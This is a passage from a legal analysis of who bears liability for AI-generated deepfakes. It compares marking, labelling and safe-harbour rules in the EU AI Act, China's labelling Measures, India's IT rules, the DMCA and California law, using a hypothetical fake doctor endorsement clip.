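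Signatories may also face lower fines. When setting a fine, an authority can choose to treat the Code commitments a company has carried out as a mitigating factor, but signing alone isn't enough. A signatory that opts out of part of the Code loses the easier way to show compliance for that part.

When the Commission approved the Code, it kept the caveat that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that authorities can still investigate signatories.

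A signatory could still argue from the text of the Act that it has complied by following the Code. Since the July amendment, Article 50(7) has required the Commission to assess whether adherence to a code is "adequate to ensure compliance" with the marking and labelling duties, and the Commission found that adherence to the Code was. The argument has some force, but the Commission's express reservation counts against it.

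The reservation also has a practical reason. The Commission expects providers to keep adapting their methods as the technology improves, but according to its questions and answers on the Code, reviews of the Code may be up to two years apart. A company could therefore follow every measure in the Code and still fall behind what the law requires.

Even if a court accepted the signatory's argument in full, the company would have proved only that it met Article 50.

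### A marked clip can still be unlawful

The clearest statement on this point is Recital 137, in the AI Act's preamble. Under it, compliance with the transparency duties "should not be interpreted as indicating" that the use of a system or its output is lawful under the Act or "other Union and Member State law". A recital doesn't create rights or duties by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the rules that follow.

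The recital's wording rules out the argument that marking, though no excuse for a prohibited system, might still count in a provider's favour under national law. A provider's lawyer might base that argument on point 25 of the European Commission's guidelines, which paraphrases the recital but mentions only lawfulness under the AI Act. The Commission also looks beyond the Act later in the guidelines, where it says that the labelling duty doesn't permit deepfakes that break other laws, such as misleading advertising. Someone who depicts a real person must also comply with the laws that protect that person's image and voice.

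Still, the recital only rules out the argument that a clip is lawful because it carries a mark. It leaves the operator free to offer the mark as evidence in a damages claim, whether under national negligence law or the EU's Product Liability Directive.

The Commission applies the same principle to complaints about content. When someone reports a post as illegal, the host must process the notice whether or not the post has a label. The host should base its decision solely on the rules for that type of content, not on the label. If the doctor reports the clip, the network shouldn't reject her complaint just because the seller labelled it "AI".

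This is easy to apply to the Commission's own examples, child sexual abuse material and infringement of copyright or trademarks. A copied photograph can infringe copyright even if everyone knows a machine copied it. Misleading advertising is harder, because whether an advertisement is unlawful depends partly on what people are likely to believe after seeing it, and a prominent label can affect that. The sensible reading is that a label has no special legal weight, but the host or court can consider it wherever the ordinary rules make people's beliefs relevant.

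Under the guidelines, a mark also does little to shift blame to the user. The Commission explains in point 94 that marking focuses on how content was made, "not on who created the content", and that providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. A provider that put the seller's account number into every watermark would therefore have trouble justifying this under Article 50. Providers also don't have to keep a full history of where a file came from and how it has changed.

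The Commission also wants companies to delete any personal data they process during detection as soon as the check ends, so the doctor would be wise to save a copy of the result.

### The fake doctor under Article 50

In the first version of the example, the supplement seller uses the generator for its business. The operator must mark the clip and give people a way to detect the mark. The seller must add a visible or audible label. It can't use the lighter labelling rules for art and satire, because the Commission excludes advertising of this type, giving the example of a fake teleshopping video in which simulated people promote a product.

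Moving abroad wouldn't necessarily free the seller from the labelling duty. The Commission considers that a deployer outside the EU is covered if it foresees people in the EU seeing the content, and gives posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example. Hiring an agency might work better, because a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. The duty would then fall on the agency, though the seller could still be liable under other law for what the advertisement claims.

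The social network doesn't have to label the clip under Article 50 if it only shows what the seller uploaded. The Commission says in point 16 that hosts in this position are not deployers, and in point 17 that a host doesn't become one by adding a label. It strongly encourages hosts to preserve marks and labels but doesn't require them to. If the network's software strips the clip's metadata during upload, the network doesn't appear to break Article 50, even though the operator had to put a mark there. The network's responsibilities under the Digital Services Act and national law don't change.

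In the second version, a private person makes the same clip at home and has no stake in the supplement. The operator's duty doesn't change. In the Commission's example, a family that makes deepfakes for its Christmas card doesn't have to label the card, but the provider must still mark the images. The labelling exemption also covers people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity, as the private maker does here.

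| Party | Business clip | Private clip |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that supplies only the model | No duty under Article 50 | No duty under Article 50 |
| Generator's operator | Machine-readable mark and a means of detection | Machine-readable mark and a means of detection |
| Person or company that makes the clip | Visible or audible label | No duty under Article 50 |
| Social network that only hosts it | No duty under Article 50 | No duty under Article 50 |

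No one has to give viewers a visible label for the private clip, so the machine-readable mark is their only remaining protection. The Act requires companies to inform people by their "first exposure" to the content. For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets this as the moment when someone wants to verify the content and uses a detector. A buyer who trusts the doctor's face and never checks therefore learns nothing from the mark, even though the operator has complied.

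A very large platform might add a label anyway. The Digital Services Act requires such platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one measure. These markings can cover a private person's clip, even one made without AI. But they are part of how the platform manages risk across its whole service, which isn't the same as a duty to label this particular clip.

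The exemption covers only activity that is both personal and non-professional, and the Commission counts any activity that regularly earns someone money as professional. A person who makes fake doctor clips every week for referral fees is therefore a deployer and must label them. Someone who is paid once for a single clip has a better argument for the exemption, although the payment makes it harder to call the activity purely personal.

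The private maker is exempt only from the AI Act's duties. The doctor can still sue him under national law, and nothing in Article 50 transfers the maker's liability to the operator. But the exemption leaves the operator as the only party with a duty under Article 50, so a regulator acting on this clip under that article could pursue only the operator.

Suppose instead that the operator had failed to mark the clip. It would risk a fine, but the doctor would still have to explain how the missing mark harmed her, since her main complaint would be the same even if the clip had been perfectly marked. According to the Commission, the marking duty benefits people who are likely to see the content, along with groups such as researchers, journalists, platforms and rights-holders. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't specifically include people depicted in the content. The buyers fit the purpose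 of the rule better, since they could argue that a detectable mark would have exposed the fake, but they would have to show that they or the platform would have checked for one.

### The ban on intimate deepfakes

Since 2 December, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that produce realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

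A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such material. It can also break it with a general image or video generator. This happens if two conditions are met:

1. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification.
2. The provider hasn't put in place reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that it has seen or heard about.

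The safeguards in question work before or during generation, or respond to abuse. The European Parliament and Council list examples in the preamble to the July amendment, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Watermarks and labels aren't among them, which makes sense because a watermark doesn't stop a system from undressing someone in an image. The victim suffers the intrusion even if every viewer knows the image is fake, so a provider could mark every image perfectly and still break the ban.

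The maximum fine is also higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky notes that the limit is the higher of these amounts for most companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

Usage records are more relevant to the ban than marks are. The preamble suggests that when providers keep control of their systems, for example by running them through a website, safeguards could include ways to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. These records could also count against a provider, because the rule requires providers to correct misuse they have observed.

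The fake endorsement falls outside the ban because it isn't intimate. But suppose the private maker with a grudge had used the same generator to make a sexual video of the doctor. The Act prohibits using a system for this purpose only if the user is a deployer, and a person acting in a purely private capacity isn't one. On that wording, the ban wouldn't apply to the maker, but the operator could face the higher fine if its safeguards were inadequate. The maker could still face criminal prosecution. The doctor would also keep any claims national law gives her to protect her image, privacy and dignity, because the amendment doesn't affect those remedies.

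## Do China's labelling rules move responsibility to users and platforms?

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, impose labelling duties on private users and hosts, who have none under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The company running the generator must also label its output, and it keeps most of its duties even when a user asks it to omit the visible label.

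None of the 14 articles in the Measures covers compensation for victims or protects a company from lawsuits if it has labelled its output. Chinese courts have had to decide who pays when generated content harms someone, and in civil cases they have mostly asked whether the company took reasonable care.

### Who has to label what

The company running a generator must add a visible label to content that might confuse the public. On a video, this means a notice on the opening screen and around the player. The company must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, stating that the content is synthetic and giving the provider's name or code and a content number. The hidden label is compulsory for all AI output, even if nobody would mistake it for real, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's study *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require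 them.

A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical details. A visible label on text can be a small "AI" in the corner, and an audio label can be the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short).

Platforms must check the metadata of what people upload and tell viewers how sure they are that AI made it. There are three levels, which Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, calls confirmed, possible and suspected:

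1. If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
2. If the metadata contains no such label but the uploader declares the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be.
3. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects AI.

In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. App stores have a smaller role. They must ask whether an app generates content and, if it does, check its labelling documents.

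Users must declare AI content when they publish it and label it with the platform's tools. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

It isn't clear how hard platforms have to look for unlabelled content. OCPL describes active detection as a duty. But Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote in February 2026 that the system doesn't make detection mandatory (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). The wording of the Measures fits Yu's account better, because platforms have to check for metadata but need to apply the "suspected" label only to content in which they detect traces.

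### Why regulators divided the work

Yu presents the division of duties as a way of "reinforcing the responsibilities of all actors". Generators label content at the source, platforms check and record, app stores verify, and users declare. Regulators wanted the system to establish which content is synthetic, who generated it and where it came from.

Yu attributes the lighter duties mostly to cost. Small websites would have struggled with watermarks, so the rules rely on metadata. Recording every platform that a file passes through would have made tracing easier but also increased storage and processing costs, so the hidden label only has to record the most recent platform. Yu doesn't argue that users should take over a generator's liability for harm.

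Generators still do most of the labelling. Yu reports that in the first four months, the main generators labelled more than 150 billion items, while the main platforms added notices to more than 220 million. The gap doesn't measure how many people broke the rules, since people leave much of what they generate unpublished.

### Article 9: content without a visible label

Under Article 9, a provider may hand over content without a visible label if a user asks for it. The provider must first make clear in its user agreement that the user must label the content and is responsible for using it. It must also keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The Chinese text, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, specifies that these logs include information about who received the content, but doesn't mention prompts.

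This transfers the duty to add the visible label to the user. The CAC explained in questions and answers published with the Measures that users who receive unlabelled content must declare it as synthetic and label it before publishing it. The CAC said it was responding to the needs of society and industry. OCPL gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose the use of AI but doesn't want a large mark across the picture.

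The provider keeps its other duties. It must leave the hidden label in the file, so the content still carries the provider's name when the user publishes it. The CAC also says that a provider may use Article 9 only if it doesn't break other laws. A user's request therefore doesn't allow a provider to produce something it would otherwise have to block.

The phrase "usage responsibilities" is more ambiguous, and an operator might read it as making the user liable for any harm the content causes. Even on that reading, the operator's terms can't take away the claim of the doctor in the fake endorsement, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it and she didn't. The terms might let the operator recover money from the supplement seller after paying her.

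The log helps her only if she acts quickly. If she finds the clip eight months after the seller received it, the operator may already have lawfully deleted the record identifying the seller.

Some companies charge for the option, allowed by Article 9, of content without a visible mark. OCPL found that Dreamina, an image and video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, puts the mark on content for free users but not for paying users. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, explains the legal requirements to users who want the unmarked version.

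In April 2026 the CAC took action against Dreamina, known in China as Jimeng AI, and two other ByteDance products for failing to implement the labelling rules effectively. Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reports that the regulator gave no details of the penalties. It is unclear whether the action was related to the paid option for unmarked output. OCPL's study, written after the action, still described that option, which is weak evidence that regulators tolerate its sale.

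### What courts expect of generators

The first Chinese ruling on infringing AI output came from the Guangzhou Internet Court on 8 February 2024, before the Measures existed. A website called Tab produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, when users typed his name. The company holding the Chinese rights sued. Tab's operator argued that China's 2023 rules on generative AI didn't apply to it, because it used another company's model. The court disagreed, because those rules also cover companies that provide a service by connecting to someone else's system.

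King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* describes three failures of care that the court found. The website had no channel for complaints, it didn't warn users against infringing other people's rights, and it didn't mark its output. The operator had to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and stop producing Ultraman pictures.

The missing mark therefore counted against the company, but only when the court considered damages. The court found infringement because the pictures were similar to the original character, and a label wouldn't have changed that. But the court also said that marking protects rights-holders as well as the public, which could help other private claimants rely on a missing label.

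A second Ultraman case concerned a platform where users uploaded pictures and trained LoRA models, small add-ons that make an image generator reproduce a particular character or style. The platform claimed the safe harbour for network services, arguing that users had supplied the material. In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement, though the platform itself hadn't copied Ultraman.

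According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court rejected that defence because the platform had promoted Ultraman models on its homepage, it earned money from memberships, and the add-ons produced the character reliably enough for the platform to foresee infringement. The user agreement also said that the platform wouldn't review what users uploaded, and the court treated this disclaimer as a sign of a passive attitude and evidence of a lack of care. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the rights-holder had asked for, and an appeal court upheld the result that December.

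In a similar dispute in Shanghai, a user had trained a LoRA model on Medusa, a character from the series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and shared the resulting images. The court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan and cleared the platform, which had complied with its takedown obligations, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). In the Hangzhou case, by contrast, the court held that the platform should have known about the infringement and hadn't taken effective steps against it, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The two outcomes suggest that a platform can leave liability with the user if it responds properly to complaints, but not merely by disclaiming responsibility in its terms.

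### When warnings helped the company

The clearest case of warnings helping a provider involved a chatbot. In June 2025 a user asked it about a university and got false information about one of the campuses. When he corrected it, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Zhejiang Legal Daily (2026) reports that after he gave it the university's admissions information, the chatbot replied that it had been wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

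The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. It held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise and that nothing in the case made the chatbot's words a promise by the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. The judges thought strict liability would burden providers too heavily and slow innovation.

According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court then divided the provider's duty of care into three parts. Providers have a stricter duty to review harmful and illegal content. They must clearly tell users that AI output may be wrong, with more specific warnings where someone's safety or property is at stake. They must also use industry-standard accuracy measures, with higher requirements for services such as healthcare.

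The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in prominent places in the app, and the court accepted that these met the duty to warn. The court also relied on the company's security filings and evidence of technical safeguards. The user had suffered no actual harm. The notices were part of a successful defence, but they might not have been enough alone.

Those notices were for the person using the chatbot, but the doctor in the fake endorsement never saw the generator's welcome page and isn't complaining that she believed its output. The court's leniency about inaccurate answers would also help the operator less if the clip counted as illegal content, which calls for stricter review.

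Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, advises AI companies to keep dated versions of their warnings and records of how they label content, so that they can prove what they did. But a disclaimer won't help every business that uses AI. Under a national customer service standard that took effect in September 2026, businesses can't refuse to honour a promise simply because a chatbot made it, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

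### Fake reviews and defamatory videos

Two rulings from 2026 are closer to the fake doctor clip. In Hangzhou, the operator of a well-known social media platform sued two companies over a tool that wrote posts in the platform's style. Users could enter a product's name and get several hundred words of invented personal experience. The Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports that the court ordered the companies to pay 100,000 yuan because they hadn't taken reasonable care in how they ran the tool or in what it was for.

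The platform sued the toolmakers rather than the people who posted the reviews, and the toolmakers paid. But the toolmakers had designed and advertised their tool for imitating posts on that platform. The operator of a general video generator could argue it had done nothing comparable for supplement sellers.

In March 2026, a Beijing court held a user responsible for AI-generated videos about a dead livestreaming host and ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been under pressure to stream for 15 hours a day. His agency had sued over the damage to its reputation (China Daily, *Court holds users liable for generated content online*, 2026).

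The user hadn't labelled the videos or cited sources, and both omissions counted against him. But the court also held that people must check whether AI content is true before they publish it, so a label alone probably wouldn't have protected him.

### Prison for people who ran AI services

Chinese courts have also convicted people who ran AI services even when users had requested the illegal output. In a case that became public in autumn 2026, a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, sentenced six people to prison terms from three years and one month to three years and ten months. They had bypassed a model's safeguards and charged users for pornographic chats and images.

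The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework built by the defendants, who had substantive control over the output. Legal Daily's *"训练"AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) quotes the judge, Zhu Zhanglin, as saying that "technological neutrality" is no defence and that the people behind the service were the makers of the content.

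On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai appeal court upheld prison terms of four years and 18 months for two people behind Alien Chat, a companion app. The court changed the offence from making obscene material for profit to making and distributing it. The evidence included records of users' conversations. Examiners had sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them as obscene, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *"国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案"二审宣判* (2026).

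Both groups had deliberately defeated a model's safeguards to sell illegal content, so the cases offer little guidance on a company's responsibility when someone misuses its ordinary generator. But they do rule out the broad argument that whoever types the prompt is the only maker of the output.

### Whom the enforcement campaigns hit

Police were punishing users for spreading AI-generated rumours before the Measures took effect. In March 2025 a man named Xu used an app's AI writing feature to invent a story about a celebrity's gambling losses and posted it online. Geopolitechs reports that he received eight days of administrative detention.

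Since then, the published totals have mostly covered accounts and posts. In February 2026, the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode (2026). MLex's *China removes 241,000 mislabeled short videos in content-labeling crackdown* (2026) reports that by July, a campaign that began in May had led platforms to remove 241,000 short videos, act against 21,000 accounts and add or correct 1.27 million labels.

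The largest total comes from a wider campaign against AI misuse, which by 2 September had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts, along with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These figures cover impersonation, vulgar content and harm to children as well as false information, so they don't show how many people broke the labelling rules. The campaigns also overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases twice.

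Platforms do much of this work themselves, both under pressure from regulators and for their own reasons. OCPL found that Rednote, a social network built around personal recommendations, handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 that involved accounts run by AI. Rednote also warns users that it may show unlabelled AI posts to fewer people and suspend repeat offenders.

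Comparing the numbers of accounts and companies makes enforcement look more one-sided than it is, because one order against a generator can affect all its users. In September 2026 the CAC published the case of a Sichuan company whose AI mini-program (a small app inside WeChat) had neither visible nor hidden labels. The regulator ordered the app offline. The company had also skipped a required security assessment, so the missing labels weren't the only reason.

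In another case from the same batch, a company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to other companies' models. It received a warning and an order to correct its practices because it hadn't completed its own security assessment. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) advises such businesses not to assume that every duty rests with the company that trained the model.

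OCPL finds that the two main enforcement bodies also have different targets, with the CAC concentrating on generators, platforms and app stores, and the Ministry of Public Security on people who use AI to spread false news. The Measures set no scale of fines and refer to other laws for penalties. Experts in Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) complained that the consequences of breaking the rules were still unclear.

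### The fake doctor clip in China

Suppose the supplement seller, the video generator and the social network are all in China. The video generator's operator has to put a notice on the clip and its own name or code in the metadata. The seller wants people to believe the endorsement, so it asks for a version without the notice. If the operator agrees under Article 9, it has to state the seller's duties, record who received the clip and leave the metadata in place.

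The seller must then declare the clip as AI-generated when posting it. If he uploads the original file without declaring it, the network should find the hidden label in the metadata and tell viewers that AI made the clip. If he uploads a screen recording instead, that label is lost. He has probably broken the ban on removing labels, and the network has to warn viewers only if it detects other traces of AI.

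The hidden label would be more useful to the doctor than the visible "AI" label, which doesn't show whom to sue. The hidden label identifies the operator and includes a number that the operator could use to find the seller's account, if its records link the number to the account. Xinhua reports that researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that tracing responsibility in one cross-border investigation into AI-generated fake news took 12 hours instead of the usual 72.

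The hidden label doesn't have to name the user, and the European Commission's guidelines also keep the creator's identity out of the marks. But a Chinese provider must put its own name or code in the file, which the EU's Code only encourages. With a working Chinese label, the doctor can therefore identify the operator before the seller.

Her claim against the seller looks strong after the Beijing ruling. Her claim against the operator would depend on what care it took, including whether it had a complaints channel, what it told users about other people's rights, and whether it could have recognised and blocked the request. Earlier Chinese rules, as OCPL notes, also call for separate consent from a person whose face or voice a tool edits, and she gave none.

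If the operator followed Article 9, she couldn't easily blame it for the missing notice. But she could point out that someone had asked for an unmarked video of a real doctor recommending a pill. If the operator had charged extra for the video, she could add that the operator profited from the risk, as the Hangzhou platform did.

A court would also look to the first document on AI disputes from China's highest court. The document, released on 8 September 2026, covers deepfakes, according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). The civil rulings on generators and users described here all came before it.

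If a private individual made the clip at home, the operator and the network would have the same duties. The maker would also still have to declare the clip, because the Measures have no exemption for personal use. Unlike in the EU, failing to declare it would be a violation, which the doctor could use against the maker.

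## Has any legislature made marking or disclosure a condition of immunity?

India has made labelling a condition of immunity since 20 February 2026. Online services there that let people make or share realistic synthetic media must label it, and a service that doesn't can lose its protection from claims over users' content. But the protection is for intermediaries, and the Indian government hasn't settled whether a company running a generator is one.

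In 1998, the US Congress attached a technical condition to hosts' protection from copyright claims, but the condition has had almost no effect. Two bills in the current Congress would limit liability for companies that use digital fingerprints or publish documents about their models. California already requires AI companies to mark images, audio and video, but gives them no protection from other claims in return.

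### Copyright's unused condition

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a host from damages when a user uploads an infringing file. The host must register an agent to receive complaints, remove material promptly after a valid notice, and have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. It loses the protection if it knows about an infringement and does nothing, or if it profits directly from infringement it could control.

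The host must also accommodate "standard technical measures", which copyright owners use to identify or protect their works, and must not interfere with them. A measure qualifies only if it meets three tests:

1. Copyright owners and service providers developed it by broad consensus, in an open and voluntary process across industries.
2. Anyone can get it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
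3. It doesn't impose substantial costs on service providers or substantial burdens on their networks.

The US Copyright Office reviewed Section 512 in 2020 and found that no measure had yet qualified. The consensus test helps explain why, because hosts are among the parties that have to agree, and agreeing would add a condition to their own immunity. In 2022 Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy proposed a bill that would let the Library of Congress designate measures instead. Critics feared that the government would require upload filters, and the bill did not pass before that Congress ended.

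The condition mattered in at least one case. In 2013 an artist sued CafePress, a site that prints customers' pictures on merchandise, over copies of his work. CafePress deleted the metadata from images that customers uploaded. In 2014 a federal court in California declined to rule before trial that the site qualified for the safe harbour, partly because deleting metadata might count as interfering with a standard technical measure.

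If a legislature ties immunity to a technical standard, it needs to name the standard or say who chooses it. Otherwise, the companies that would have to meet the condition can keep it from ever applying. The DMCA's definition would also fit AI marks poorly, because it covers measures that protect copyrighted works. A watermark showing that a model made a clip has a different purpose, and the clip may have no copyright.

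In 2024 the Harvard Law Review suggested that AI companies might claim copyright in the outputs they watermark. That idea is now mainly of historical interest, since a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The claim would also be risky for the operator in the fake doctor example, because if it said it was the author of the clip, it could hardly argue that the supplement seller had made it.

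### India's labelling condition

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act exempts intermediaries from liability for third-party information only if they observe "due diligence", which government rules define. The government was therefore able to make labelling a condition of immunity without a new statute. The IT ministry announced the change on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates.

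According to Hogan Lovells, the rules cover audio and visual material that a computer has created or altered so that it seems real. They exclude routine good-faith edits and improvements for accessibility. The duties apply to intermediaries that offer tools for making or spreading the covered material, according to the industry body DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026).

These services must take reasonable technical measures to stop people from making or sharing unlawful synthetic content. They must prominently label all other synthetic content and embed permanent metadata, or another provenance mechanism, with a unique identifier. According to Chambers, they must also not let anyone remove or suppress the label or metadata. A draft would have required the label to fill 10% of the visible area, but the final rules only require it to be prominent.

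Large social networks also have to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the content if it is. This goes further than China's rules, which don't require platforms to run active detection, according to an official at the Chinese regulator. If the supplement seller falsely declares that the doctor's clip is real, an Indian network still has to check his claim.

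A network that knowingly permits unlawful synthetic content fails the due diligence test, according to a summary of the rules on the legal site Mondaq. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told Parliament on 29 July that intermediaries breaking the rules would lose the Section 79 exemption, as reported in ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He didn't say whether a service that misses one label would lose the exemption only for that item or more widely.

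The rules also deal with a problem like the one Prodigy faced in 1995, when moderating its message boards increased its liability. One way to qualify for the Indian exemption is not to select or modify the information transmitted, so a host might worry that it would lose the exemption by filtering. Under Rule 2(1B), a host doesn't lose the exemption by removing synthetic content in compliance with the rules, even if it uses automated tools. Saket, a law graduate writing for the legal news site LawStreet, calls this a "vital legal safeguard".

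Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reports that a platform has three hours to act on a valid government or court order, down from 36. It has two hours to act on a complaint about nudity, intimate images or impersonation, so the doctor's complaint would probably qualify. Officials argue that 36 hours was too long once a clip had gone viral. Critics reply that platforms will rely on automated removal and take down satire and political commentary, and that smaller services will struggle with the cost. Platforms have a reason to remove anything doubtful, because they risk their immunity only by leaving a clip up.

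The rules' effect on AI companies is much less clear. Prasada was asked whether generative AI systems count as intermediaries, and whether the government would issue separate guidelines for systems that generate content and those that only give access to other people's content. He replied that it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, and he announced no guidelines.

The operator of the video generator could argue that it is an intermediary, because the rules impose duties on intermediaries that offer tools for creating synthetic content, and those duties would make little sense if no generator could be one. But Section 79 protects only third-party information, and the model itself produced the doctor's moving lips and imitated voice. A court could find that the operator is an intermediary with a duty to label, and still refuse to treat the clip as third-party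 information. The operator would then have to meet the conditions of the exemption without being protected from its main risk, which is liability for what its model generates.

A developer that only licenses its model to other businesses has an even weaker claim to the exemption, because it neither stores nor transmits anything for the public. The social network is most likely to benefit. It can keep its exemption while the doctor pursues the seller, if it checks the seller's declaration, labels the clip and responds to complaints in time.

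### California requires marks but offers no immunity

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and the Act took effect on 2 August 2026. On 30 September, an amending law, SB 1000, replaced much of it with immediate effect. The Act had covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, and SB 1000 removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

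The provider must embed a "latent disclosure", one that people don't readily perceive, in images, audio and video, but not in text. The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) requires the disclosure to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, as far as technically feasible. The provider must also offer a free tool for reading it, or direct people to a suitable tool from another company.

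The original Act also required providers to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 dropped that requirement. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are still the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from. Both arguments appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

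Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. A provider that left its system unmarked for 30 days would owe at least $150,000. The Act doesn't specify whether each unmarked file is also a separate violation. If it is, a provider whose system generates many files could owe far more. The doctor can't sue for these penalties because only the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can.

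#### When a licensee disables the marks

The Act also makes developers responsible for some of what happens after they license a model. Suppose the firm running the video service licenses its model from a larger developer and disables the watermark. Under the original law, reproduced in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the developer had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning this.

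SB 1000 gave the developer a choice between ending the firm's right to use the system and notifying the firm that it is breaking the law. The developer must do one of these within 72 hours of discovering the change. A firm that receives this notice has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, and must tell the developer which it did. If the firm doesn't reply, or says it did neither, the developer must report the firm to the attorney general.

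TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that a June draft of the bill made developers police their customers. It also warned that companies supplying AI to businesses could face liability for content they knew nothing about. But the enacted law penalizes breaking the marking rules, not a clip's content, and doesn't require developers to monitor or investigate their licensees. Because the duty to act depends on knowledge, however, a developer that never checks on its licensees will have to act less often than one that does.

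#### Platforms and other claims

From 1 January 2027, *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) extends the law to large online platforms, including social networks with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what they find and, where technically feasible, not knowingly strip it out. Websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly provide generators that don't mark their output. Makers of cameras and recorders will have similar duties for devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028.

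California's ban on stripping data resembles the DMCA's rule on technical measures, but a platform can't prevent the duty from arising by withholding its agreement, because the law relies on specifications that a standards body has already adopted. A platform that breaks the rule faces a daily penalty but doesn't lose its immunity from other claims.

The Act does not protect compliant companies from other claims. Its closest provision to a safe harbour is a clause ending any earlier lawsuit under the Act over conduct that SB 1000 has made lawful. An operator that marks the doctor's clip perfectly avoids the daily penalty, but she can still pursue her claim over the use of her face.

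The Act may even make it harder for the operator to blame the seller. The reading tool can't reveal anyone's personal information without that person's express consent. A provider also can't require users of its generator to give personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Read literally, this rule stops the operator from demanding the seller's name, since marking a video doesn't require it. A court might read the rule more narrowly, because paid services need billing details.

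### How SB 813 lost its immunity clause

California considered giving AI developers immunity in exchange for safety certification rather than marking. The March 2025 version of the bill, SB 813, would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

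A later version of the bill replaced immunity with a presumption. If the model was certified when someone was hurt, the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the successive drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, creating a system for the state to designate organisations that can verify AI safety. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Over about 18 months, the bill went from barring lawsuits entirely to treating such an audit as evidence that a jury can reject.

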